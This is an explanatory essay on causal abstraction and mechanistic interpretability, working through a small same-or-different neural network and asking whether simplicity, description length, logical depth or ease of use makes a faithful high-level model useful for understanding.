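# What makes a causal abstraction useful for understanding: simplicity, size and other criteria

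## Causal models at two levels, and why a correct abstraction can still be useless

A causal abstraction is a coarse causal model that correctly predicts the effects of intervening on a more detailed system. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure rather than the paths of its molecules, and a political scientist may explain an election by the behaviour of a few large groups rather than individual voters. Both descriptions leave out nearly all the detail but still support claims of the form "if you changed this, that would follow". Over roughly the last decade, computer scientists and philosophers have worked out exact definitions of when such a model is correct. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) lists applications of the theory to weather patterns, human brains, batteries, epidemics and artificial neural networks.

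Correctness is a weak requirement, though, because a single system usually has many correct abstractions, and some of them would teach a person nothing. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) supplied the definition that much of the later work builds on, and they noted that they had no criterion for choosing among the models that satisfy it. Simplicity is a natural candidate, but whether it is the right criterion depends on what "simple" means and on what else a model needs before it helps anyone understand the system.

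### Two levels and a map between them

A causal model is a set of variables. Input variables depend on nothing else in the model, and every other variable has a function that determines its value from the values of other variables. Running the model means setting the inputs and applying the functions in order to compute the rest. An intervention sets a variable by hand, overriding its function. This can change variables downstream but not upstream. For example, in a sound causal model of the weather, forcing a barometer's needle to "storm" does not cause a storm.

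*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives a small example with two levels. Ninety-nine people vote on a proposal, and the campaign can run any combination of two advertisements. The low-level model has 102 variables: one for each vote, one for each advertisement and one for the total. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the advertisements affect all members of a group in the same way. A high-level model can therefore use just six variables: the two advertisements, the number of votes in favour from each group, and who won. The abstraction map assigns each low-level state to a high-level state, in this case by adding up the votes within each group and checking which side has the majority.

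Whether the high-level model is correct depends on how it behaves under intervention. Write $L$ for the low-level system, $H$ for the high-level model, $\tau$ for the abstraction map, and $\omega$ for a second rule that pairs each low-level intervention $i$ with a high-level one. The condition is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ on some agreed list. The left side describes one route to a high-level result: intervene on the detailed system, let it run, and apply the map to whatever comes out. The right side describes another: look up the matching high-level intervention and run the high-level model instead. Both routes have to end in the same place every time. When they do, the high-level model is an *exact transformation* of the low-level system, in the terms of Rubenstein and colleagues, whose original version compares probability distributions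 over outcomes where the equation above compares single outcomes. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call a general form of this equation the fundamental rule of abstraction, though they also report that the field has no unified formalism and no consensus on which of several related definitions suits which situation.

A lot depends on the list of interventions. In the election, the list contains only the advertisements. It excludes "make voter 3 vote yes" because that doesn't fix any group's total and so has no clear high-level counterpart. Leaving interventions off the list is often reasonable. A commenter on Wentworth's *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, an online review of Beckers and Halpern's paper, points out that nobody needs temperature to behave well when someone freezes half a room and burns the other half so that the average energy balances out.

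But a short list of permitted interventions can also make unrelated models exact transformations of each other. Beckers and Halpern show that this happens with any two models if the only permitted "intervention" is to leave everything alone and each model has just one possible starting condition, because a map can then send every state of one model to the single state in which the other ends up. In their less extreme example, one model has a variable $X_2$ that copies $X_1$, the other has two unconnected variables, and a convenient choice of permitted interventions again makes each model an exact transformation of the other.

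They fix this by tightening the definition in steps. They expect one version, *constructive abstraction*, to be the most useful in practice. It assigns each high-level variable a separate group of low-level variables, and the map computes the high-level variable's value from that group alone. Some low-level variables may belong to no group and are ignored. The map also determines which low-level interventions match which high-level ones, so nobody can choose the pairing to get the result they want. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any map of this kind breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one.

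### A thirteen-variable network and a circuit of three gates

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It uses a task from psychology that tests abstract reasoning in infants and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The answer is "yes" if one pair is two circles and the other is two squares. It is also "yes" if one pair is a circle and a square and the other is a star and a triangle.

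The low-level system is a small neural network that solves the task. It has four inputs $X_1,\dots,X_4$, two layers of four hidden units (here $H_1,\dots,H_4$ and $K_1,\dots,K_4$) and one output $Y$, thirteen variables in total. Each unit adds and subtracts values from the layer before and then applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0:

$$H_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(X_1-X_2),\quad H_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(X_2-X_1),\quad H_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(X_3-X_4),\quad H_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(X_4-X_3)$$

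$$K_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(H_1+H_2-H_3-H_4),\quad K_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(H_3+H_4-H_1-H_2)$$

$$K_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(H_1+H_2),\quad K_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(H_3+H_4)$$

$$Y=\mathrm{ReLU}(K_1+K_2-0.99\,K_3-0.99\,K_4)$$

The high-level model is a circuit with seven variables. It has four inputs $A_1,\dots,A_4$, each 0 or 1, and three identical gates. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Gate $B_1$ compares $A_1$ with $A_2$, gate $B_2$ compares $A_3$ with $A_4$, and gate $C$ compares $B_1$ with $B_2$.

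The abstraction map leaves the inputs unchanged. It sets $B_1$ to 1 when $H_1$ and $H_2$ are equal and to 0 otherwise, and sets $B_2$ in the same way from $H_3$ and $H_4$. It sets $C$ to 1 when $Y$ is 0 and to 0 when $Y$ is positive. It omits the $K$ units, which belong to no group.

Here are two ordinary runs and one intervention.

| What happens | $H_1$ to $H_4$ | $K_1$ to $K_4$ | $Y$ | Network after the map: $B_1, B_2, C$ | Circuit: $B_1, B_2, C$ |
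|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Input 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Input 1, 1, 0, 1, with $H_1, H_2$ set to 1, 0 (in the circuit: $B_1$ set to 0) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the top row, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the correct answer is "no", which both models output. The bottom row has the same input, but the experimenter has changed the result of the first comparison to "different". Both results are now "different", so the relations agree and the answer changes to "yes" at both levels.

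A short argument covers the remaining cases. Let $p=H_1+H_2$ and $q=H_3+H_4$. On 0/1 inputs $p$ is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it does not, and $q$ does the same for the second pair. The output is then

$$Y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q|-0.99\,(p+q)\big),$$

which is 0.01 when exactly one of the two pairs matches and 0 otherwise. That is the circuit's final gate. Because $Y$ depends on the hidden layers only through $p$ and $q$, the argument holds just as well when an experimenter sets the hidden units by hand.

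The last two weights must be $-0.99$, and any copy of the paper that shows them as $+0.99$ has a misprint. With plus signs, two unequal pairs would give $Y=1.98$, which counts as "no" when the right answer is "yes". The output formula for the larger version of this network in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues subtracts the corresponding terms.

The match breaks down if an experimenter sets both $H_1$ and $H_2$ to 1. No input can make them positive together, since $X_1-X_2$ and $X_2-X_1$ have opposite signs. The map classifies them as "same" because they are equal, but $p$ jumps to 2 and the network behaves as if something were different. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore restrict interventions on the hidden units to values that some input actually produces. The match also doesn't hold for arbitrary decimal inputs. If the first pair differs by 0.001 and the second by 1, the network's output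 is about 0.008 and the answer is "no", although both pairs are unequal. The circuit is faithful to the network on 0/1 inputs and reachable internal values, and any claim of faithfulness needs a similar qualification.

### Three faithful models of the same network

The circuit is one of several exact abstractions of the network. The network is also an abstraction of itself, with a map that changes nothing. At the other extreme, we can remove every hidden unit and connect the four inputs directly to the output, which leaves a table with sixteen rows, one for each combination of 0s and 1s. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that a causal model can represent any input-output behaviour in this way.

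| High-level model | Variables | Connections | Interventions it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 13 | 24 | Inputs and every hidden unit |
| The circuit | 7 | 6 | Inputs and either pair's comparison |
| The table | 5 | 4 | Inputs only |

All three satisfy the condition on interventions exactly, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer one to another.

Using the network as a model of itself adds nothing to what its owner already had. The table is smaller than the network, but it leaves out what an inquirer would want to know, which is how the network computes its answer. On 0/1 inputs, the answer is "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even, and that rule treats all four inputs alike. The table therefore fits the actual circuit, which compares input 1 with 2 and input 3 with 4, but it fits equally well a circuit that compares 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, or one that compares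 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Nobody could tell from its sixteen rows which of these circuits the network resembles inside.

Picking the smallest model therefore goes wrong here if size means the number of variables or connections. Counting rows instead favors the circuit, whose three gates need four rows each, twelve in total, while the table needs sixteen. The gap widens quickly with more kinds of object. The table needs 81 rows for three kinds and 10,000 for ten, while a circuit of "same or different" gates keeps its seven variables and its one rule. But the even-number rule replaces all sixteen rows with half a line of text, and it hides the mechanism as thoroughly as the table does. Any case for simplicity has to start by choosing a measure, because that choice can decide which model counts as simplest.

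### Testing an abstraction by swapping internal values

Nobody can write out a proof like the one above for a trained network with millions of units, so researchers test a proposed abstraction on a sample of interventions. They usually use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the value of some internal part. Then they run it on another input, the base, while holding that part at the recorded value. The bottom row of the table of runs is an example, with 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base, 1, 0, 0, 1 as the source, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ as the part. The recorded values are always ones that some input produces, which avoids the problem with setting $H_1$ and $H_2$ both to 1.

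*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the two models give the same output, when the experimenter makes the corresponding swap in each:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\Pr_{i}\big[\text{output of } L_i \text{ after the map} = \text{output of } H_{\omega(i)}\big].$$

The probability is over swaps $i$ drawn from a distribution the experimenter chooses. If base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary input-output accuracy. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues supply code for their larger network, which works on three shapes. The code checks the match on all 81 inputs, all 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and all 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources.

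The measure detects errors that do not show up in the input-output table. The wrong circuit, which compares input 1 with 3 and input 2 with 4, has perfect input-output accuracy. Suppose we align its first gate with $H_1$ and $H_2$, then swap the aligned parts for all 256 combinations of a base and a source. In the network, the result depends on inputs 1 and 2 of the source and inputs 3 and 4 of the base. In the wrong circuit, it depends on inputs 1 and 3 of the source and 2 and 4 of the base. The outputs agree only when inputs 2 and 3 stand in the same relation (equal or unequal) in the source as in the base, which happens in 128 cases. The wrong circuit therefore scores 50 per cent, which is chance level, while the right one scores 100.

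The measure cannot rank the three faithful models. The network scores 100 per cent as a model of itself, and so does the table, which cannot fail because it has no internal parts to swap.

### Understanding and the feeling of having understood

To say that the circuit is more helpful than the other two, we need to define "helpful". Geiger, Harding and Icard start from a tradition in the philosophy of science, associated mainly with James Woodward, in which explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it, and so answering "what-if-things-were-different" questions. With one addition, this gives a working definition of understanding: a person understands a system to the extent that they can say what would happen if things were different, *without running the low-level system*.

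The addition matters because otherwise anyone with a copy of the weights and a computer would understand every neural network perfectly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues observe that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about such a network, since vectors, weights and activation functions account for everything it does, yet people still don't grasp the principles behind its behaviour. A person who has only the thirteen-variable model is in that position, and has to do the network's arithmetic to find out what follows from a change. A person with the table can look up what any input leads to, but can't tell from it what would happen if the first comparison came out wrong. A person with the circuit can answer both questions in their head.

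Understanding in this sense is an ability, which other people can test by asking questions and checking the answers against the system. Someone can have either this ability or the feeling of having understood without the other, so how clear an explanation seems is poor evidence of how much it enables a person to do. The wrong circuit is as tidy as the right one, and a person who learned it would probably find it just as clear. Their confidence would grow as they checked it against all sixteen inputs and found no mistake, but their answers about swapped internal values would still be wrong half the time. Conversely, someone might memorise the table and answer every question about inputs correctly without feeling that they understood the system any better.

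### What would have to be simple?

The suggestion that a useful abstraction must be simple is ambiguous, because an abstraction has several parts.

To be useful, a causal abstraction may need a simple high-level model. Researchers can measure simplicity by counting the model's parts, or by its description length, the number of bits needed to write the model down in a fixed language.

Simplicity may instead concern the abstraction map. The map from the network to the circuit depends only on whether two numbers are equal and whether a third is positive. Other maps are far more complicated. If unrestricted translations are allowed, meaning any reversible recoding of the low-level variables before grouping them, a complicated map can make a simple model fit a system it should not fit. Anyone who uses the high-level model on the real system has to master the map too.

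Finally, it may concern the list of exceptions, the cases in which the high-level model gives the wrong answer. The circuit has infinitely many exceptions on decimal inputs, but one sentence describes them: it fails when both pairs are unequal and one gap is less than 1/199 of the other. A model that is only approximately right may instead fail in thousands of cases with no pattern, so its user cannot tell when to trust it.

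Complexity can also move between the high-level model, the map and the list of exceptions. If a network is used as a model of itself, the map is trivial and there are no exceptions, but the high-level model is as complicated as the system. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a less extreme case, a network that behaves like the circuit except on a single input. One can keep the circuit and record that input as an error, or write a new gate that includes the odd case, which removes the exception but makes the model harder to state.

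## The view that understanding needs a simple high-level model

One view is that the faithful models worth having are the short ones. The argument starts from the fact that people can keep only a little in mind at once and carry out only a few steps without pen and paper, whereas a brain or a large neural network has millions of parts or more. If a person understands such a system, whatever they have in their head must be far smaller than the system.

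Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, presents this idea as a dilemma about the smallest mental state that would be enough for understanding some complicated thing. If that state fits in a particular person's mind, it is simpler than the thing. If it doesn't fit, it can't be what we mean when we say that this person understands.

One objection is that science often improves understanding by making things more complicated. For example, physicists came to understand heat better by moving from a few laws about temperature to the statistics of enormous numbers of molecules. Wilkenfeld, a philosopher of science, answers that people who understand heat this way don't keep all the details in mind. They know the general principles by which randomly moving molecules produce heat, and they can work out more when they need it.

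The dilemma shows only that a model in someone's head must be smaller than the system. The view also requires a reason to prefer the shorter of two models that both fit in the head, and the dilemma doesn't provide one. To justify that preference, Wilkenfeld relies on the stronger claim that understanding *is* a kind of compression.

### Understanding as compression

Under Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands something better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. The context determines which information is useful. Understanding therefore involves both a short description and a process for generating useful information from it.

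His main example is a proof that a system of logic is sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A fellow student once memorised such a proof word for word for an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers much less. She knows the rules of the system, the general plan of the proof and has some skill at arguments of that type, and she can rebuild the rest from these. Similarly, almost nobody can recite the first fifty Fibonacci numbers, but anyone who knows that each is the sum of the previous two can produce them.

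A critic suggested to Wilkenfeld that only usefulness matters in his definition of understanding, so "useful knowledge" would be as good a definition. He replies that understanding lets a person go beyond what they have stored. Someone who can derive one new result from a theory is worse off than someone who can derive hundreds from the same starting point, so the ratio of output to stored information matters, and compression measures that ratio.

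Causal models fit Wilkenfeld's account well. The model is the stored description, and running it is the process that produces answers to questions about interventions. A small model that can be used to answer many such questions has the high ratio of answers to size that Wilkenfeld looks for.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply the idea to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks by the causal processes inside them. They list "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, including accuracy, precision and unification (how well an explanation connects separate observations). They rate three virtues as most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness and being "hard to vary". A fruitful explanation succeeds with data that were not available when it was devised. An explanation is hard to vary if no small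 edit would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity.

To show why simplicity matters, they consider a complete record of the computation that produced a network's output, which they call the straightforward explanation. This record is causal, precise and perfectly accurate, but it gives no insight because it does not compress the original weights at all. They add that a highly complex abstraction would have no clear advantage over the network itself.

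The example can't show that a lack of simplicity is what makes the straightforward explanation useless, because by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own scoring that explanation also fails on fruitfulness and on being hard to vary. They rank simplicity highly, but say that how to measure it is still an open question for interpretability.

### Counting parts and counting bits

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity, and a lower score is better on each. *Parsimony* is the number of entities in an explanation, which for a causal model could mean its variables or its connections. They use *conciseness* to mean description length, and *complexity* to mean the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation.

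Counting a model's parts is an easy way to measure its simplicity, but the count can easily mislead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it is often unclear what should count as one entity. A count also gives an intricate part the same weight as a trivial one. For example, merging ten yes-or-no variables into a single variable with 1,024 values lowers the count by nine without making the model any simpler.

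The choice of measure also affects research. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually judge the result's simplicity by counting the features active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length instead solved three problems with this method. For example, it gave a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary and stopped features from splitting needlessly into finer ones.

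Description length requires a coding convention. The earlier circuit of "same or different" gates, extended to sixteen inputs that are each 0 or 1, has fifteen gates. Eight compare pairs of neighbouring inputs, four compare pairs of those results, two compare the results of the four, and a final gate gives the answer.

A table can describe this circuit's behaviour, with one row for each of the $2^{16}=65{,}536$ combinations of its sixteen inputs. If the order of the rows is fixed, the table only needs to list the outputs, at one bit each, so it takes 65,536 bits.

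Another way is to list the gates. If we number the inputs 1 to 16 and the gates 17 to 31, 5 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Each gate needs 4 bits for its table, which has one output for each combination of its two inputs, and 5 bits for each input to identify where it comes from. That is 14 bits per gate and $15\times 14=210$ bits in total.

But the fifteen gates are all alike and their wiring follows one pattern. Suppose the language has 32 built-in instructions, one of which means "apply this gate to neighbouring pairs, then to neighbouring pairs of the results, for a given number of rounds". The description then needs 5 bits for the instruction, 4 for the gate and 4 for the number of rounds, 13 in total.

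| Description | Bits for 16 inputs | Bits for 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Table of outputs | 65,536 | $2^{1024}$ |
| List of gates | 210 | 26,598 |
| "Repeat one gate in a tree" | 13 | 13 |

The list of gates grows with the circuit because a larger circuit has more gates and needs longer numbers to identify them. The last description stays the same length because the four bits for the number of rounds can store either 4 or 10.

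These numbers strongly support the view, but they don't show that we should choose the shortest description. The even-number rule is about as short as the tree rule and gives the same 65,536 answers. The same answers also come from 638,512,875 different trees, one for each way of pairing the sixteen inputs and then pairing the results. If the network doesn't pair its inputs in the order we numbered them, stating the pairing takes about 30 more bits, and the faithful description is then longer than the even-number rule, which ignores the mechanism.

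### The two-part code

The remedy is to add the cost of a model's mistakes to its length. Wilkenfeld adopts a version of this idea from statistics, the principle of minimum description length. To send some data $D$ to another person with the help of a model $M$, one first sends the model and then whatever the receiver still needs in order to recover the data exactly:

$$\text{total bits}=\text{bits for } M+\text{bits for } D \text{ given } M.$$

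A model that is too crude makes the second term large, and a model that fits the noise in the data makes the first term large. Wilkenfeld uses this to explain why compression matters. His example has 22 data points scattered around a curve. A tenth-degree polynomial follows the points more closely than a quadratic, but it will probably do worse on new data because it has fitted the noise. He accepts the awkward consequence that if somebody wanted to understand only those 22 points, the tenth-degree curve would give more understanding than the quadratic with 22 separate corrections.

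Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used data compression to explain when a high-level description picks out something real. He printed six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program drew the same five black bars in each, then added different amounts of noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can instead use a two-part code, which sends a rule ("ten rows of ninety: ten black, then ten white", and so on) followed by a list of exceptions. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can find that description.

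Dennett gives no bit counts for the exceptions, but they are easy to estimate. This estimate allows 50 bits for the rule and the number of wrong dots. Listing the position of each wrong dot then takes another 10 bits per dot. A more efficient code numbers all the possible sets of $k$ wrong dots and sends only the number of the actual set, which takes about $\log_2\binom{900}{k}$ bits.

| Wrong dots | Rule plus list of positions | Rule plus number of the set | Dot by dot |
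|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 140 | 120 | 900 |
| 90 (10%) | 950 | 468 | 900 |
| 225 (25%) | 2,300 | 775 | 900 |
| 450 (50%) | 4,550 | 945 | 900 |

With half the dots wrong, neither code shortens the description, and Dennett agrees that the pattern has gone in his noisiest picture. At noise levels in between, whether the pattern counts as real depends on the code. At 25 per cent noise, the bars count as a real pattern if we number the sets of wrong dots but not if we list the dots' positions, although a person sees the bars at once. Dennett must have something like the more efficient code, which numbers the sets, in mind, since he says that the rule makes the noisiest picture only trivially longer to describe.

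The same calculation shows why the wrong circuit for the four-input network was no use. A circuit with three gates takes 30 bits under the convention above (each gate needs 4 bits for its table and two 3-bit numbers for its sources). Suppose the data are the outcomes of the 256 swaps of internal values. The right circuit predicts them all, so the total is 30 bits. The wrong circuit gets 128 of them wrong, and specifying which 128 takes about 252 more bits, for a total of 282. Listing the 256 outcomes directly takes only 256 bits, so the wrong circuit, like the bars at 50 per cent noise, doesn't shorten the description. Its errors follow a rule, but anyone who worked out that rule would in effect have found the right circuit.

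So a model with the right mechanism can compress the data better than one with the wrong mechanism, provided that the data include the results of interventions. In Wilkenfeld's definition, that requirement has to come from the clause about useful information, because a short description length doesn't guarantee it.

### When the short rule is the problem

Dennett's best-known example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, is on if exactly three are, and is off in all other cases. This rule produces shapes that behave like objects. A "glider" of five cells moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks. People have shown that a general-purpose computer could be built out of such parts, using about $10^{13}$ cells, and programmed to play chess. Someone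 who knew that the grid was running a chess program could predict what it would do next by working out a good move, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. This prediction may be wrong, because stray debris may break the machine or the program may play badly, but it takes far less computation.

Dennett describes the saving as compression, which is partly right, since a chess position is much shorter to write down than the state of $10^{13}$ cells. But the low-level rule is already extremely short, and shorter than the rules of chess. Much of the gain for someone predicting the next move comes from having less work to do. A low-level system can therefore have a very short description that takes too much work for anyone to use.

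Size doesn't reliably indicate this either. For example, a 64-bit adder is a circuit that adds two numbers of 64 binary digits each. A standard design uses five gates per column, or 320 in all. Each column takes in two digits and a carry and produces one digit of the sum and a new carry. The adder's table of outputs would have $2^{128}$ rows, and a full list of its gates takes about 7,000 bits. Yet a description of one column, which takes about 50 bits, and an instruction to repeat it 64 times while passing the carry along specify the whole circuit. Children learn the same procedure for decimal numbers. If an engineer connected 320 gates at random, the list of gates would be as long, but there would almost certainly be no description nearly as short as the adder's.

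The logistic map is the opposite case. It is a rule for turning one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

$$x_{n+1}=4x_n(1-x_n).$$

Starting from 0.3, the sequence continues 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, and so on. A small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step on average, so someone who knows that value to ten decimal places knows almost nothing about the value after forty steps. They can still predict that, for almost every starting value, a third of the numbers in the long run will fall below 0.25. The same short model is therefore useful for predicting the overall distribution, but not any particular distant value.

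Rule 110 needs no decimal places but is difficult for a different reason. It acts on a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and updates them all at once. A cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. The rule fits in eight bits, one for each combination of three cells. But the value of a cell $N$ steps ahead depends on $2N+1$ cells of the starting row, and working it out by applying the rule takes $N^2$ updates, or a million for a thousand steps. There may be no general shortcut. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, so no single procedure can answer every question about its long-run behaviour.

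### Logical depth

The computer scientist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this hidden work, which he called logical depth. He applied it to strings of symbols. His first idea, as *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts, was to define the depth of a string as the running time of the shortest program that prints it. This turned out to be unstable. The shortest program may take an age to run while another, only a few bits longer, finishes almost immediately, so a tiny change in the lengths of the two programs could produce a huge change in depth. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) gives the same reason for considering programs that are *almost* the shortest. If $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, the depth of $x$ with a tolerance of $s$ bits is

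$$\mathrm{Depth}_s(x)=\min\{\text{running time of } p : p \text{ prints } x \text{ and has at most } K(x)+s \text{ bits}\}.$$

A random string is shallow. No program much shorter than the string can produce it, so the best program just contains the string and an instruction to print it. *Measuring complexity* (2019) remarks that such a program explains nothing. A million zeros are also shallow, because a very short program prints them quickly. A string is deep only if it has a short description that takes a long time to unpack. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) suggests life as the prime example. It also gives a more formal example, the central column of a pattern that a cellular automaton produces, for which $N$ steps take a number of operations proportional to $N^2$.

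Bennett's measure is a limited guide to useful models. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) points out that no program can compute it in general, and the same is true of $K(x)$. It also describes the work of an idealised computer, which may easily do things that are hard for people. A relative version from the same paper measures the time it takes to produce one string when given another, which is closer to what a user of a causal model needs to know. If the given string contains the model and a question, and the other string is the answer, relative depth is roughly the work of using the model. That work is 15 gate lookups for the sixteen-input tree and 64 columns for the adder, but up to a million updates for a question about Rule 110 a thousand steps ahead.

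Interpretability researchers already have a similar practical measure. In the Compact Proofs method, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard as promising, researchers turn an explanation of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain level. An explanation is better if its proof guarantees a higher accuracy and takes less computation to check. The crudest proof runs the network on every combination of input values, which takes 65,536 runs for sixteen binary inputs. If the network consists of fifteen separate gates in a tree, researchers only need to check four cases for each gate, or sixty in all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody yet knows how to get informative results from the method for much larger networks.

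A better version of the view is that a useful high-level model is both short and quick to use. Wilkenfeld's definition already leaves room for this, because it requires a process that the person can carry out. He doesn't require them to do everything in their head. He argues that a scientist whose computer has frozen may still understand a theory, because she knows what kind of result to expect and how to use the computer to get it. But someone who only knows which button starts the program understands very little.

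### Does the answer depend on the language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so it seems that one could make any favoured model the simplest by choosing the language. Suppose the only available gate outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Each "same or different" gate then takes five of these, so the sixteen-input tree needs 75 gates, and listing them takes 1,050 bits instead of 210. But in a language with a built-in word for "an even number of 1s", the whole input-output table takes only a few bits.

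The most blatant way of doing this would be to call one of Dennett's pictures "F" and send that single letter. Dennett replies that a language has to be general. A system that named every possible picture of 900 dots would need $2^{900}$ names, some as long as the dot-by-dot description, so giving one picture a short name saves nothing overall.

If $A$ and $B$ are general-purpose programming languages, a standard theorem guarantees that the shortest description of an object in $A$ is longer than its shortest description in $B$ by at most a constant. The constant is the length of a program that translates from $B$ to $A$, so it is the same for every object. Wilkenfeld can therefore say that the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive enough and there is plenty of data.

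The theorem is of little help in comparing short models, because a translator between languages may take thousands of bits. That is negligible beside a gigabyte of data but more than the entire length of the circuits above. In a general-purpose language without the convenient tree instruction, the program for "repeat one gate in a tree" might well be longer than the 210-bit list of gates for sixteen inputs, although it would be much shorter than the list for 1,024. A change of language preserves large differences, such as that between 210 or 1,050 bits and 65,536. But it can reverse small differences between two models that are each short enough to remember, and those differences matter to someone choosing between explanations. One could compare such models in the language in which the person already thinks, but simplicity would then depend on the person as well as the model.

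### Short models that are hard, and long ones that are easy

Even in a fixed language, the shortest model may not be the easiest to understand. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks why people generally find linear models and decision trees so easy to interpret, and why some more general statistical models keep part of that advantage. He finds that these models are interpretable in different ways, which is a reason to doubt that one number such as description length could account for them all.

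Both of his main cases can be long without being difficult. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With five hundred inputs, it takes a lot of bits to write down, but a person can work out the effect of changing one input with one weight and one multiplication. A decision tree that asks up to ten yes-or-no questions about each case may contain 1,023 different questions, but a person answers at most ten of them to reach a result. Rule 110 takes only eight bits to write down, but it is much harder to use than either.

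Wilkenfeld discusses a similar objection from logic, based on an argument by Paul Humphreys about systems that replace "and", "or" and "not" with a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which gives a false result only when both its inputs are true. A system built on one connective is more unified than one with several, but people find it much harder to understand. Wilkenfeld replies that for most people such a system involves brute memorisation, not compression. On his account, the person must be able to use the short description to reconstruct the information they need. By that standard, a code for the repeated symbols in a proof wouldn't help a human reader, though it might suit a computer very well.

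This reply saves the view, but if compression counts only when a person can unpack it, a description's length in bits no longer measures how good it is. We need to know what people can do with the description. The reply also risks making the view true by definition. If every short description that fails to help is declared not to be real compression, no example could count against the view. Wilkenfeld avoids this as long as we can test separately whether someone can reconstruct the information.

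Length may also need to be combined with structure. *Compressing Graphs* offers a model in which what a person understands is compressible and has the form of a graph, so how the pieces connect matters as well as their total length. This idea is attractive for causal models because the linear model and the decision tree are easy for a reason that can't be judged from the total number of bits: a person can answer a question by looking at a small part of the model.

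### A condition of understanding, or a sign of it?

The view may reverse cause and effect. People who understand a system can usually describe it briefly, but the brief description might be a result of their understanding. The logician would then need so few notes because she already grasps how the proof works.

Wilkenfeld explicitly holds that understanding consists in having a small core of information and being able to rebuild the rest from it, and that this ability is not merely a result of understanding. As evidence, he contrasts the logician with the student who had memorised every line of the proof. But the contrast doesn't settle the matter. If understanding is the ability to answer what-if questions, we can explain the student's failure more simply, without mentioning compression, because he couldn't have said what would happen to the proof if someone changed one of the rules.

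The two accounts differ on someone with unlimited memory who has memorized the answer to every question about the sixteen-input circuit. The list has about 940 billion answers, because each of the fifteen gates may be left alone, forced to 0 or forced to 1 for each of the 65,536 inputs. This person has noticed no pattern and just looks up each answer. They still understand the circuit by the ability test, but on Wilkenfeld's definition they understand it less well than someone who gets the same answers from the tree rule. Wilkenfeld points out that people with excellent memories can store things in both forms, as most adults do with the multiplication table, but that does not apply to someone who has only the list.

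The ability test is the better guide here because anyone can apply it without first deciding how the information is stored. Under this test, people need simplicity to understand a system because of human limits, not because simplicity is part of what understanding is. The difference hardly matters in practice for large systems, since no one could learn 940 billion answers and everyone who passes the test will have found a shorter way to produce them.

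Ayonrinde and Jaburi value simplicity for another reason. They define explanatory virtues as reliable indicators of truth, so for them a simple explanation is more likely to be correct, other things being equal. This is useful when evidence is scarce. It matters less when researchers can check a model's faithfulness directly by testing the network, and it gives no reason to prefer the shorter of two models known to be exactly faithful. The argument from finite minds does give a reason to prefer the shorter model, but only when the longer one is too much for the person to hold in mind or use.

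Even that argument is weak for small systems. Wilkenfeld was late home from work because a meeting had run long, and he says his six-year-old daughter understood why perfectly well, although she had almost nothing to compress. He says his wife, who has sat through such meetings, understood it better because she could work out from the same fact what had probably kept him there and how he had felt about it. Both had heard an equally short explanation, so her advantage came from what she already knew about meetings.

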